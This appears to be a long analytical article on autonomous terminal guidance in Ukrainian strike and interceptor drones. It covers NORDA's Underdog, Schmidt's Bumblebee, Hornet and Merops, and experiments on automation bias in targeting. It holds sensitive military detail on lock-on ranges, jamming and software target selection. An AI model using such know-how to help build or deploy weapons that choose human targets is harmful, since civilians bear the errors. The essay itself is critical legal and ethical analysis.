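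Carey concludes from conditions like these that the requirement for a human to approve every lethal engagement is "effectively dead". That claim is too strong for Underdog, which starts its pursuit only after a pilot has approved it. He is more convincing when he says that the human contribution often ends at lock-on, hundreds of metres from impact.

Early Underdog modules could take over for the last 400 metres, and by summer 2025 the fifth version of the software had extended this to 2,000 metres. NORDA had supplied front-line units with more than 50,000 modules by the time Chivers' article appeared. That is a large number for a young company, but it is about the same as the number of fibre-optic drones supplied in one month at the rate Shmyhal gave.

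The ranges published in 2026 are not much longer. In November LB.ua's *NORDA Dynamics розробляє систему навігації без GPS та ШІ-модуль автодоведення для дронів* (2026) reported that a coming version would detect and track moving objects up to two kilometres away in good weather. The bigger change is that a neural network will find targets, which pilots have so far had to spot themselves. It will recognise nine classes and highlight them on the screen while the link lasts. The pilot can switch between the highlighted objects and must still approve the attack. NORDA's chief executive, Nazar Bihun, hopes to have fully autonomous strike missions in early 2027, which would remove that approval.

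### What can change before impact

At 70 miles an hour (31 metres a second), a drone covers 400 metres in about 13 seconds and 2,000 metres in about 64 seconds. The table shows how far other people could move in those times, assuming a steady speed and a stationary target.

| Distance at target lock | Time to impact | A person walks (1.4 metres a second) | A car drives (50 kilometres an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
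| 400 metres | 13 seconds | 18 metres | 180 metres |
| 1,000 metres | 32 seconds | 45 metres | 440 metres |
| 2,000 metres | 64 seconds | 90 metres | 890 metres |

A pilot who locks onto a target from further away decides with a worse view, and people have more time to reach the target before impact. If the pilot locks onto a parked army truck from 400 metres, a pedestrian who could reach the truck by the time of impact is already within 18 metres of it, and the pilot has a fair chance of seeing them. From 2,000 metres, the pedestrian could be 90 metres away behind a house, and a family car that could reach the truck in time could be most of a kilometre down the road. Through the same lens, the truck also looks only a fifth as wide from that distance.

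If the truck is driving away at 50 kilometres an hour, the drone gains only about 17 metres on it each second. Starting 2,000 metres behind, the drone needs nearly two minutes to catch the truck, which by then has travelled more than a kilometre and a half, possibly into a village that the pilot never looked at.

These are times to impact, and the time without control may be much shorter. If the pilot locks on at 2,000 metres and jamming cuts the link at 500, the pilot has 48 seconds to cancel the strike, and nobody can cancel it in the last 16. The crew may therefore not need all of a long lock range. A careful crew with a good link can also wait and lock on from closer in, but they must guess when the jamming will start, and they lose the strike if they wait too long.

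The most obvious risk is that a civilian arrives, which is more likely in some places than others. Carey cites a description of movement near the front as close to suicidal. Few civilians drive there, so a pilot who has checked that a track is empty can reasonably expect it to stay empty for 13 seconds. That assumption is less safe further back, where people travel to work and to the shops.

Surrender is a different problem because a lawful target becomes an unlawful one. If a soldier drops his rifle and raises his hands after target lock, a pilot with a working link would have to break off the attack. Software that tracks his outline would continue, since he still looks like the same man. Proportionality may still permit a strike after a civilian arrives, but it cannot justify attacking a soldier who is clearly surrendering. A long uncontrolled approach is therefore harder to justify when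 the target is a person than when it is an unoccupied vehicle. Surrender hardly matters for interceptors, because a Shahed drone has no crew.

The lock can also slip to another object. Tracking software generally follows a target by matching its image from one video frame to the next. If the truck passes behind trees, or another truck drives in front of it, the software may then follow the wrong object. A pilot with live video would often notice. Under jamming, nobody would know that the drone had attacked something no person had chosen until another drone filmed the wreck.

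### Hit rates and wrong targets

The published figures provide limited evidence of how often guided drones hit their targets and almost none of what else they hit. The Ministry of Defence's trial in September 2026, which six of seven manufacturers passed, required two hits in three attempts. This is a weak test of accuracy, because a module that hits half the time would pass it half the time. If all seven modules were equally accurate, six passes would be a typical result for a hit rate of about three in four, but with so few attempts the real rate could be considerably higher or lower.

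Combat figures come mainly from companies with a commercial interest. Palladyne AI says NORDA's products have been used in tens of thousands of real-world engagements, but does not give the share that succeeded. According to a sales pamphlet, the Bumblebee, a drone from former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's venture, scores direct hits in over 70 per cent of attacks. NORDA's bulletin board lists confirmed hits on Russian artillery, trucks, radars and tanks, but hits alone are not enough to calculate a success rate.

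No 2026 count of wrong-target strikes by guided drones appears to be public. Such strikes would be hard to count because jamming that cuts the link also stops the pilot's video, so the crew never sees the drone's last view of its target. Unless another drone was overhead, an investigator would have to work backwards from the damage. Ukraine's practice of confirming successful strikes on video does not help much, because a strike on a farmer's van, for example, would not be recorded as a success.

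The errors probably also vary a great deal between products. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says its forces use more than 70 different systems that rely on AI and computer vision to strike targets. Bihun told the technology site ITKeyMedia that Underdog needed eight months of bug fixing after the first samples went to the front, and that use at the front exposed problems nobody could reproduce in a laboratory. The company then released software updates every week or two in response to users' reports. Frequent updates help accuracy, but they can also make a pilot's knowledge of the system's failures out of date within a couple of months.

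According to Delo.ua, a sergeant in a Ukrainian anti-drone unit said that computer vision spots small targets faster than people do but still depends heavily on the weather. He thought the hardest part was getting the drone to the right area and finding the target before the automatic mode begins. People still do most of that work, so even perfect guidance would not correct a crew's mistake in identifying the target.

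### The comparison with fire-and-forget missiles

Defenders of terminal guidance can point out that armies have used similar weapons for decades. A soldier firing the American Javelin anti-tank missile, in service since 1996, locks its seeker onto a tank, fires and takes cover while the missile steers itself. As with Underdog, a person selects the target and approves the attack, and software follows the target's image. Few lawyers would call the Javelin unlawful merely because nobody can recall it after launch.

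In some respects the drone gives its crew more control than the missile does. The pilot can fly up to the target and look at it before committing, and may be able to cancel the attack during part of the approach. A jammed drone without guidance still carries its explosive and may come down anywhere, so one that reaches the truck its pilot chose could well be safer for people nearby.

The comparison weakens at longer ranges because the drone is slower. A Javelin takes roughly 15 seconds to fly 2,000 metres, while the drone in the example takes 64. The drone needs 13 seconds to fly 400 metres, which is about the Javelin's time over 2,000. An army that accepts the Javelin therefore has little reason to object to a 400-metre lock on a truck, but the missile is a weaker precedent for a lock from 2,000 metres on an inhabited road.

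Some missiles fly without human control for longer. The Harpoon anti-ship missile can travel for several minutes and uses its own radar to find a ship near the end of its flight. Navies accept this partly because the sea is fairly empty, but the missile can still hit the wrong ship. During an American exercise near Hawaii in 1988, a Harpoon with a dummy warhead homed in on an Indian merchant ship, the *Jagvivek*, instead of its practice target, and killed a crew member.

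Price also affects the choice of targets. A Javelin costs as much as a great many FPV drones, so soldiers mostly save it for vehicles and fortified positions. Drone crews can afford to attack one man on foot, who may surrender while the drone is approaching. The missile is therefore a weak precedent for such attacks.

So despite the comparison, a crew still has to ask how long this drone will fly alone, what it will fly over, and whether they have a better way to make the attack. The duty of precaution covers the choice of weapon, and a fibre-optic cable lets the pilot watch the road until impact. If a crew has both kinds of drone and civilians use the road, the fibre-optic one is the better choice, even though the cable costs nearly $1,000.

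## Eric Schmidt's claim and how his company's drones work

Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, makes armed drones and argues in public for keeping a human in the loop. His public statements are about weapons in general, and he has said very little about his own. Outsiders have learned about his drones from the soldiers who fly them, sales pamphlets, American test events and Russians who have examined a captured one.

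### The company and its names

Schmidt's drone business has used at least four names. C.J. Chivers's article in the New York Times Magazine lists White Stork, Project Eagle and Swift Beat. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) reports that Swift Beat has since become Perennial Autonomy. The venture began in secret, so it is unclear whether White Stork and Project Eagle were earlier names for the same firm or separate companies.

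Schmidt chaired the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board from 2016 to 2020 and led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence from 2018 to 2021. In a talk at Stanford in 2024, he called himself "a licensed arms dealer" and said he had started making drones after seeing Russian tanks destroy apartments with elderly women and children inside. By that autumn, his company had hired former Ukrainian soldiers to train front-line crews near Kyiv. In July 2025, he and President Zelenskyy announced a partnership to supply Ukraine with AI-powered drones, mainly interceptors to bring down the Shahed drones Russia launches at Ukrainian cities.

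The company sells three main products. The Bumblebee is a quadcopter that crews fit with an explosive charge. Schmidt told a Milken Institute (2025) audience that the ordinary FPV drones making up most of Ukraine's production were "not very sophisticated". The Bumblebee is a far more elaborate version of these drones. The Hornet is a fixed-wing strike drone with a longer range, and Merops intercepts Shahed drones.

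The company's American business grew in 2026 and consists mostly of counter-drone work. On 30 January the Pentagon signed a $5.2 million contract for the Bumblebee V2, which destroys other drones by ramming them, according to Fletcher (2026), *US Army to debut FPV Bumblebee V2 drone interceptor next month*. A three-year contract for counter-drone systems followed in June, according to a company release in UAS Magazine, *Perennial Autonomy awarded $500 million IDIQ contract to deliver counter-drone systems*. Contracts of this type normally set a ceiling and leave the quantities to later orders, so the company may earn much less than $500 million. In August the 2nd Marine Division finished several days of training in which it tested the company's drones for reconnaissance and attack, according to Singsit (2026), *US Marines test Perennial Autonomy drones for recon and attack*.

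### What Schmidt has said about human control

In December 2024 Schmidt told PBS that the "correct model" was to keep people well back and put the weapons up front, "networked and controlled by AI". He also said a human in the loop was essential. According to DroneXL (2024), he meant that people would approve AI-generated battle plans.

In a television appearance that year, apparently the same interview, he raised the worry about a "Dr. Strangelove" situation. In Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film of that name, a doomsday device launches a nuclear attack automatically. Schmidt said a weapon making the decision on its own "would be terrible". DroneXL later summarized Chivers's article and placed this remark at Stanford, but Chivers attributes it to television and quotes the Stanford talk separately, so DroneXL probably merged the two occasions.

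Approving a battle plan is a looser requirement than approving an attack. A commander who approves an evening of strikes on a supply road approves the road, the hours and perhaps the types of vehicle, but may never see the trucks. If software then picks which trucks to hit, the human is at best on the loop. Schmidt's 2024 version of "human in the loop" therefore already allowed weapons that do not meet the usual definition.

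Schmidt has also taken a stricter position, calling a human in the loop a vital safeguard for nuclear weapons, drones and other autonomous weapons, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. He said human operators should make the final decision, and warned that shrinking decision times put meaningful human control at risk.

In 2026 Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema magazine, asked Schmidt whether drones would eventually replace humans in decisions to kill. Gardels reports in *AI & Drones* that Schmidt said no, humans would still play the central role. But he expected them to be "on the loop", supervising and stepping in when something looked wrong, and "not necessarily authorizing each individual shot". When jamming cuts a drone's link to its operator, he said, "every serious military" will want the drone to complete the attack alone rather than go to waste.

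Together, these statements show a shift in Schmidt's position rather than a reversal. In 2024 he was mostly saying what should happen, while Gardels asked him what would happen. His argument that the side with fewer restraints may win was a warning. A drone that finishes an engagement alone is also consistent with his earlier position if a person approved the target before the link failed.

His tone did change, though. He told Gardels that supervising without approving each shot was "the algorithmic form of the delegation down the chain of command" that armies have always practised. He was justifying the change as well as predicting it, but this is not a very good justification, because a lieutenant ordered by a captain to lead an attack can refuse an unlawful order, notice that the enemy has surrendered and stand trial afterwards. Schmidt still insisted that humans must remain in the loop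 for nuclear command. In the remarks NTI reported, he applied that rule to drones too.

According to Dagens PS's Swedish report *Varningen*, Schmidt told NBC News in September 2026 that people cannot manage a swarm of a thousand drones but a computer can, and that computers would therefore draw up the battle plans within the swarm. He may well still have had in mind a person who approves the plan, as he did in 2024, but the quoted remark does not mention one. Fakti.bg's *Eric Schmidt* and Newsbomb's *Πρώην CEO της Google* also cover the interview, but focus on Russia's faster drones and the race to mass-produce new weapons.

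Schmidt does not appear to have promised publicly that the Bumblebee or the Hornet keeps a human in the loop. Through a public-relations firm, he declined Chivers's requests for comment. The claim about his own drones therefore rests on his general views and on what their users report.

### The strike at Borysivka

One morning in 2025, two soldiers from Ukraine's Khartia Brigade flew a Bumblebee over Borysivka, a small occupied village on the Russian border. Chivers identifies them as Lipa, the pilot, and Bober, the navigator. A surveillance drone had spotted signs that a Russian drone team had moved into abandoned warehouses at the edge of the village. Another pilot had already attacked the warehouses twice with ordinary quadcopters, but Russian jammers had stopped both attacks.

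Lipa lined up the attack while one of the drone's two cameras focused on the eastern side of a building. Bober checked the picture, then a digital map, and agreed that they had found the target. Lipa said "Locked in" and flipped a switch that handed the steering to the software. The drone lost its connection to the two men on the way down and continued on its own, adjusting its heading and speed. It hit an outside wall and exploded. Another drone filmed the result, but it was unclear whether any Russians were hurt. Lipa expected any survivors to change their location.

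The human decision was fairly careful. Two people looked at the target and checked the picture against a map, and the warehouse could not move. They knew less about who was inside, since they were relying on signs that the surveillance drone had seen earlier. People chose the building and approved the attack, but once the link had gone nobody could stop it, even if a villager had walked up to the wall in the last few seconds.

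Lipa was controlling the Bumblebee over the internet, which lets a pilot work far from the front. In the summer of 2025 Schmidt visited Kyiv and watched a Khartia team hit a Russian military van with one from roughly 300 miles away. The crew needs a stable connection to a ground station and a working link from there to the drone, so the pilot's control can fail at either link.

### Whether a Bumblebee needs a person

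Chivers reports, citing Ukrainians who work with the Bumblebee, that Schmidt's engineers have not programmed their weapons for full autonomy and that a person must designate the drone's target before it attacks. DroneXL's summary attributes the statement to the engineers, which makes it sound more like a manufacturer's guarantee. The users are in some ways better witnesses, because they have flown thousands of missions and are not selling the drone. But they can describe only how it behaves when they fly it, and its software may have functions they have never used.

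The Bumblebee already has most of the parts it would need to attack without a person. Its target recognition draws green squares around soldiers, bunkers, vehicles and other drones, often before the pilot has seen them, and its terminal guidance can pursue whatever the pilot marks. Connecting the two so that the drone attacks what it recognises without waiting for the pilot would probably be mainly a software change, so the company could remove the human from the loop without building a new drone. During the early combat trials, the developers regularly issued updates that crews downloaded remotely.

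The updates have also made the drone easier to fly. Serhii, a pilot who is Khartia's chief technical consultant, told Chivers that the first Bumblebees needed a professional pilot but a "newbie" could now fly one. This helps an army short of pilots, but it also means that someone can hit a target despite having very little experience of judging whether it is the right one.

Some people cite two Russian analyses as evidence that the Bumblebee is fully autonomous. In April 2025 the Center for Integrated Unmanned Solutions, a drone manufacturer near Moscow, published findings from a Bumblebee that had come down near the front. It nicknamed the drone "Martian" because it assumed the design came from the small helicopter NASA flew on Mars. According to its report, the drone could fly complex routes in total radio silence, without navigation systems or a human pilot.

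A month later the Novorossiya Assistance Coordination Center, an ultranationalist group that trains and equips Russian soldiers, published a 49-page report by Aleksandr Lyubimov. He had found a photograph of a broken Bumblebee on Reddit, posted by a user who had obtained the drone from rubbish thrown out at a Michigan National Guard facility. Lyubimov saw no effective countermeasures to the drone, though he noted "childhood flaws" and thought it was poorly protected against the weather.

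The findings Chivers quotes from these reports are about flight and resistance to jamming. They are consistent with what happened at Borysivka, where the drone flew by itself after a person had chosen the building. A wreck can show that a drone has a powerful processor and a good camera, but it is much harder to tell whether somebody had to press a button before the attack.

The company claims over 70 per cent direct hits, but that figure does not show how often the crew had identified the target correctly. The pamphlet Chivers obtained gives it as the rate "via autonomous terminal guidance", so it probably excludes flights that failed before target lock. A direct hit also does not always destroy the target. In April 2025 a Bumblebee hit a Russian armoured vehicle covered in anti-drone protection, but the vehicle kept moving until a second drone immobilised it.

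A Khartia captain who praised the Bumblebee also told Chivers, as other technicians did, that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. AI-enhanced weapons could still have a high hit rate, because a skilled pilot cannot steer a drone once jamming has cut the link.

Khartia's crews have also used Bumblebees to lay mines, which human-in-the-loop targeting does not cover. In one attack inside Russia, they destroyed a howitzer in a log-roofed bunker. The first Bumblebee set fire to the camouflage netting, the second broke through the roof, and an ordinary FPV drone flew in. A third Bumblebee then scattered ten small anti-personnel mines around the site. People directed all four drones, but nobody approves the explosion when somebody later steps on a mine.

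### The American tests

The US Army has been testing whether the Bumblebee V2 can recognise and hit other drones. On 22 April 2026, 20 paratroopers from the 82nd Airborne Division trained with it at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Joint Interagency Task Force 401, Paratroopers Test New Counter-UAS* (2026). Sergeant Major Kellen Rowley, of the task force that bought the drones, said its automatic target recognition let it lock onto and engage an enemy drone autonomously. In its own photo captions, the department described this capability as still under development.

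The captions seem to have been more accurate. *Interview with Lt. Col. Adam Scher* (Biesecker, 2026) describes how the task force, soldiers from the 75th Ranger Regiment and the company's engineers assessed the drone that summer at Fort Benning, Georgia, against several kinds of small drone. By the third and final week, in July, operators and Army officials thought the software was progressing but needed more development before production, according to Defense Daily's *Development Of Autonomous Targeting For Bumblebee Drone Progressing But Work To Do* (2026). In Defense Daily's *Media Gaggle With Sgt. Maj. Kellen Rowley*, Rowley, too, now said there was still work to do.

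These results do not apply directly to Ukraine, because recognising a small drone in flight differs from recognising a truck under trees, and a Ukrainian pilot can correct the software before marking a target. The tests are still useful because the customer was judging the product and had no reason to understate its performance. In July 2026 the Army did not consider the company's recognition software ready to hunt drones without human help. A buyer should want separate evidence before trusting the same company's software to identify soldiers.

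### The Hornet and the Russian accusation

The Hornet is harder to classify because it locks onto a target from 300 to 500 metres and can dive onto it even after losing contact with the operator. At its advertised cruising speed of 62 miles an hour, it would cover that distance in 11 to 18 seconds. Its sales pamphlet from early 2025 also advertised a two-metre wingspan, an 11-pound payload and a range of more than 90 miles. One costs $10,000 to $11,000, and Ukraine uses it against Russia's land corridor to Crimea, according to Glavcom's Ukrainian article *Ексголова Google розкрив головну зброю майбутніх війн*.

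If an operator marks the target, a Hornet attack is much like the Borysivka strike: a person chooses and approves the target but cannot stop the drone once the link is lost. But the drone's lock-on distance does not show whether a person or the software selected the target. Based on the advertised figures, a Hornet can fly for about an hour and a half, which is long enough to lose contact well before it finds a target.

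According to the pamphlet, the company's platform adapted to changing conditions "without human intervention", which might refer to selecting targets or only to navigating through jamming. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, said the ministry was working with Schmidt's company, along with Palantir and SpaceX, on drones that would find and destroy targets without human participation, Glavcom reports. He was describing weapons under development and did not name the Hornet. Still, the ministry, a customer of Schmidt's company, was pursuing something very close to what Schmidt had called terrible in 2024.

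Russian critics go further. In June 2026 Dmitry Kuzyakin (2026), in *IPO на крови* ("IPO on Blood"), an opinion piece in the newspaper Izvestia, accused Schmidt of testing banned AI for killing people in areas near the front. Kuzyakin is chief designer at the Center for Integrated Unmanned Solutions, the manufacturer that analysed the captured Bumblebee, so he knows the technology well, but he designs drones for the Russian side. He is wrong that the technology is banned. No treaty prohibits weapons that select human targets by themselves, and Russia helped to block negotiations on one.

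Nick Brown of Janes is a better witness because he is not a party to the war. He described Hornets finding military targets within a rough area, which supports the Russian claim that a Hornet can select its own target, at least among military equipment. His account does not establish that the drones hunt people or that nobody is watching when they attack.

Brown's and Glavcom's accounts may both be right, because an operator may mark the target while the link holds and the software may choose it when the link is lost. The software may also have changed since around the end of 2025, when Chivers wrote that no publicly known drone in the war automated every step of a mission. Neither Ukraine nor the company appears to have published how many Hornet attacks begin with a person marking the target. That figure would show how far Schmidt's general position describes his own product.

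### Why Merops is different

Merops attacks drones such as the Shahed, which has no crew who might surrender or be wounded. The law of war still applies, because wreckage may fall on a house or the interceptor may hit the wrong aircraft. But a Shahed that gets through can kill a family in an apartment block, and a raid may include hundreds of Shaheds. The case for letting software act quickly is therefore much stronger here than in an attack on a truck or a soldier.

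The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 already exempts some supervised autonomous weapons from senior review if they defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks. A supervised interceptor guarding a base could plausibly qualify. The main danger is that the software mistakes a helicopter or an airliner for a drone, so someone should know what other aircraft are nearby before launch.

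Fedorov said that Merops had hit up to 95 per cent of its targets in Ukraine, and forces have since deployed it on NATO's eastern flank. Even if that figure is right, it does not show that a Hornet can tell an army truck from a civilian van. The $500 million American contract does not show this either. It is for counter-drone systems, and does not mean the Pentagon has approved how the company's other drones choose people or vehicles.

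The table compares each product with the three promises. The entries for Merops and for the Hornet's search mode are partly inferred, because the published accounts do not describe the operator's controls.

| Product and use | A person chose the target | A person approved this attack | A person can still stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumblebee against a target on the ground | Yes, sometimes from the software's suggestions | Yes | Only while the link holds, if the controls allow it |
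| Hornet when an operator marks the target | Yes | Yes | Only while the link holds, if the controls allow it |
| Hornet when software searches an area | No, only the area | No, only the launch | Only if someone is watching and the link holds |
| Merops against a Shahed | Probably | Probably, when launching if not later | Depends on the link and the controls |
| Bumblebee V2 once its recognition software is ready | Perhaps only the area to defend | Unclear | Unclear |

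### Money and missing records

Schmidt has a financial interest in how people see these weapons. The New Republic's *The Horrifying, AI-Enhanced Future of War Is Here* notes that whoever works out what armies need for drone warfare stands to earn a great deal. Gizmodo accused him of promoting his own investments while warning the public about powerful AI. Chivers thinks Schmidt has several motives and reports that many Ukrainians are sincerely grateful to him.

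Schmidt has commercial reasons to promote both human control and autonomy. A promise of human control may reassure Western governments and their voters. The pamphlet that circulated in Ukraine advertised a platform that adapts to changing conditions without human intervention, which may appeal to soldiers whose drones keep losing their links. Schmidt's prediction that every serious army will want drones that finish an attack alone is plausible, but he has a financial interest in it because he sells such drones.

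Outsiders cannot inspect the software to see whether a person must always designate the target, or whether a brigade can switch that requirement off. Strike videos rarely help, because they show what the drone hit but not how it selected the target. Outsiders also cannot calculate the real hit rate or count the mistakes.

The company may be able to answer some of these questions. Several pilots told Chivers that the developers logged and analysed data from the Bumblebee's combat flights. If the logs record who marked each target and when the link failed, an independent examiner could compare them with the strike videos. Ukraine has good reasons to keep such records secret during the war, but it could let someone it trusts examine them and publish the totals.

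## Time, attention and trust in the machine's suggestion

Complete flight logs would show who approved each strike, but not how carefully. An approval is a judgement if the person looked for reasons to refuse and would have refused on finding one, rather than pressing the button whatever was on the screen. A high approval rate does not show which they did, because a careful reviewer of very accurate software would also approve nearly everything. How people respond when the software is wrong is better evidence.

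### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. A pilot may attack a farm truck because the software labelled it military (an error of commission), or miss a soldier because the software drew no box around him (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

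Algorithm aversion can also lead to civilian deaths. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) states that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The US Navy's inquiry described a different error, in which crew members reported that the airliner was descending although the system's data showed it climbing. In both accounts, the crew would have done better to rely on the system's data.

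### What the experiments found

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest experiment on a military task, recruited 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each had to decide whether a picture showed one of their own country's military aircraft or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds where they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer and could not see the whole aircraft clearly. In most rounds they then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst, and could keep or change their answer.

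People switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated switching rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People who had got every practice round right switched 18 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got none right. Some of the advice was correct, so these figures are better evidence of who relies on AI more readily than of who relies on it wrongly.

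In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the survey group 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right and so could not have misled anyone. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the survey group, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

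Both groups' apparent rate of rejecting correct advice, about 45 per cent, is probably much too high. Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only if the person switched answers, and their totals match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. They therefore seem to have counted people as rejecting correct advice even when those people were right from the start and had no reason to switch.

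The cadets' training may explain why wrong advice misled them less often than it misled the public, but the experiment could not test this because the training was not randomly assigned. The two surveys were also three years apart, and the cadets were better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice against 52 per cent for the public, which is about what guessing would produce. The difference in how often wrong advice misled the two groups remained after adjustment for practice scores.

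People did far worse in an experiment where they could not look at the evidence again. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 participants eight images in rapid succession, each marked with an enemy or ally symbol for about two-thirds of a second. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or ally. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they decided whether to fire a simulated missile. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases and their decision about whether to kill in 61.9 per cent. Their initial answers were 72.1 per cent accurate, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent when the robot disagreed.

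Participants did not know that the advice was random. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to model real military targeting, and a drone pilot can usually keep looking at the target. Drone warfare is more like the experiment when the picture is poor, as when a pilot glimpses a man under trees and the software labels him a soldier. Participants who gave in to the robot had been less sure of their first answer than those who resisted.

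By contrast, the experiment closest to real targeting found no automation bias. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a replica of a real AI targeting aid. Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes less readily if the software, rather than an intelligence officer, had supplied the information, especially if many civilians might die. Giving participants more detail eliminated the difference. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study.

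The result is reassuring about soldiers' attitudes to AI but is weaker evidence of how carefully they check its recommendations. For example, if soldiers approved 80 per cent of an officer's recommendations and 70 per cent of the software's, they would be showing algorithm aversion even if they had checked none of them. A reader commenting on Schneier's blog post about the study, *AI for Military Support* (2026), also wondered whether soldiers behave differently when they know researchers are watching.

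Expertise and motivation probably explain part of the disagreement between experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did something resembling their real work, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. Experienced crews may therefore be less prone to it, though experts in an experiment are not usually tired or under fire.

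People also seem readier to defer to a machine on questions of fact than on ethical ones. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, participants often refused to trust an AI adviser on ethical questions, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, nobody working unaided picked a particular person as the terrorist, but 35 per cent did after hearing that an AI had. A soldier might therefore refuse to let software decide whether to kill a man but still accept its labelling of him as a "combatant", which largely determines that decision.

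### Why most flags can be wrong

In an example with invented numbers, software watches an area where 1 person in 50 is a combatant. It flags 95 per cent of combatants and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. If 2,000 people come into view, 40 are combatants and the software flags 38 of them. It also flags 98 of the other 1,960. Despite these low error rates, only 38 of its 136 flags, or about 28 per cent, are correct.

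If a human must also approve each target, and rejects half of the false flags but none of the true ones, the approved targets are 38 combatants and 49 other people. Only 44 per cent of those approved are combatants, even though a human reviewed every one.

The general formula is:

share of approved targets who are combatants = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*) *f* (1 − *r*))

Here *p* is the share of people in view who are combatants, *d* is the share of combatants the software flags, *f* is the share of other people it flags, and *r* is the share of false flags the reviewer rejects. In the example, *p* is 0.02, *d* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.05. The table shows the effect of increasing *r*.

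| False flags rejected, out of 98 | Combatants approved | Others approved | Combatants as a share of approved targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 | 98 | 28% |
| 49 | 38 | 49 | 44% |
| 78 | 38 | 20 | 66% |
| 88 | 38 | 10 | 79% |
| 94 | 38 | 4 | 90% |
| 96 | 38 | 2 | 95% |

To make nine in ten approved targets combatants, the reviewer must catch about 96 per cent of the software's false flags. This requires the ability to tell combatants from civilians, not just general suspicion. A reviewer who rejected half of all flags at random would halve the number of civilians hit, but would also halve the number of combatants hit, so the combatants' share would stay at 28 per cent.

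Wrongly flagged civilians are hard for a reviewer to spot because they are the ones who look most like combatants to the software, such as a farmer carrying a long tool, and they may well look like combatants to someone watching the same video. A reviewer does better with other evidence, such as a view from a second drone or knowledge of who lives in the building.

On a trench line where 49 of every 50 people were combatants, the same software would flag 1,862 combatants and only 2 others, so more than 99 per cent of its flags would be correct before anybody reviewed them. An accuracy figure from a test range or a trench therefore does little to predict how the software would perform in a village.

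Better software produces fewer mistaken flags but can make people worse at catching those that remain. Someone who has seen 200 correct flags in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

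### What the software leaves out

A reviewer can reject a bad suggestion, but if the software has already discarded the alternatives, even a sceptical reviewer has nothing to compare it with. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this problem from automation bias, in which a commander can see several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. The article places more blame on institutions that reward speed than on the software.

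Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, makes the related argument that AI agents built on large language models can hide conflicts in the data from a commander. Suppose radar detects a vehicle moving at 45 miles an hour and a camera detects one moving at 38. An agent could treat these as the same vehicle and show the commander one dot on a map. If there are actually two, the commander will not know that the readings differed. Davidovic concludes that armies should not use such agents to combine battlefield data when lives depend on it, though she concedes that it is unclear to what extent they do so now. Her conclusion seems too broad, because software could show a person the conflicting readings. But doing that for every conflict would lose much of the speed that makes the agents attractive.

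### One operator, many drones

The time available for each decision is roughly the number of minutes multiplied by the number of people deciding, divided by the number of decisions. With ordinary FPV drones, decisions come slowly because a pilot flies one drone at a time, and at common distances more than 20 minutes can pass between launch and the final approach. This is frustrating during a Russian assault, but it gives the crew time to think about the target.

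Pasika, from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, removes much of that wait. In *Ukranian Drones*, a repost of his article, Chivers describes watching crews train with it. The drones take off, fly to a chosen point and hover there without anyone touching the controls. One pilot can manage dozens of them this way. The drones calculate their positions from the arrival times of radio signals, so they don't need satellite navigation. In the exercise Chivers saw, two teams gathered five drones over a field. Pilots were then to take over and fly them to their targets by hand.

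Pasika therefore automates the trip but not the attack, so the time available for each attack depends on how many pilots take over when the drones arrive. Suppose 24 drones gather a mile from the enemy with enough battery for ten minutes. Six pilots would have two and a half minutes for each attack, including about 50 seconds to fly the final mile at 70 miles an hour, when the pilot is at least looking at the target. A single pilot would have 25 seconds for each attack, too little to fly the drone in. That pilot would either lose most of the drones or use target lock, which would let one person approve all 24 attacks in the ten minutes, with 25 seconds to find, identify and check each target.

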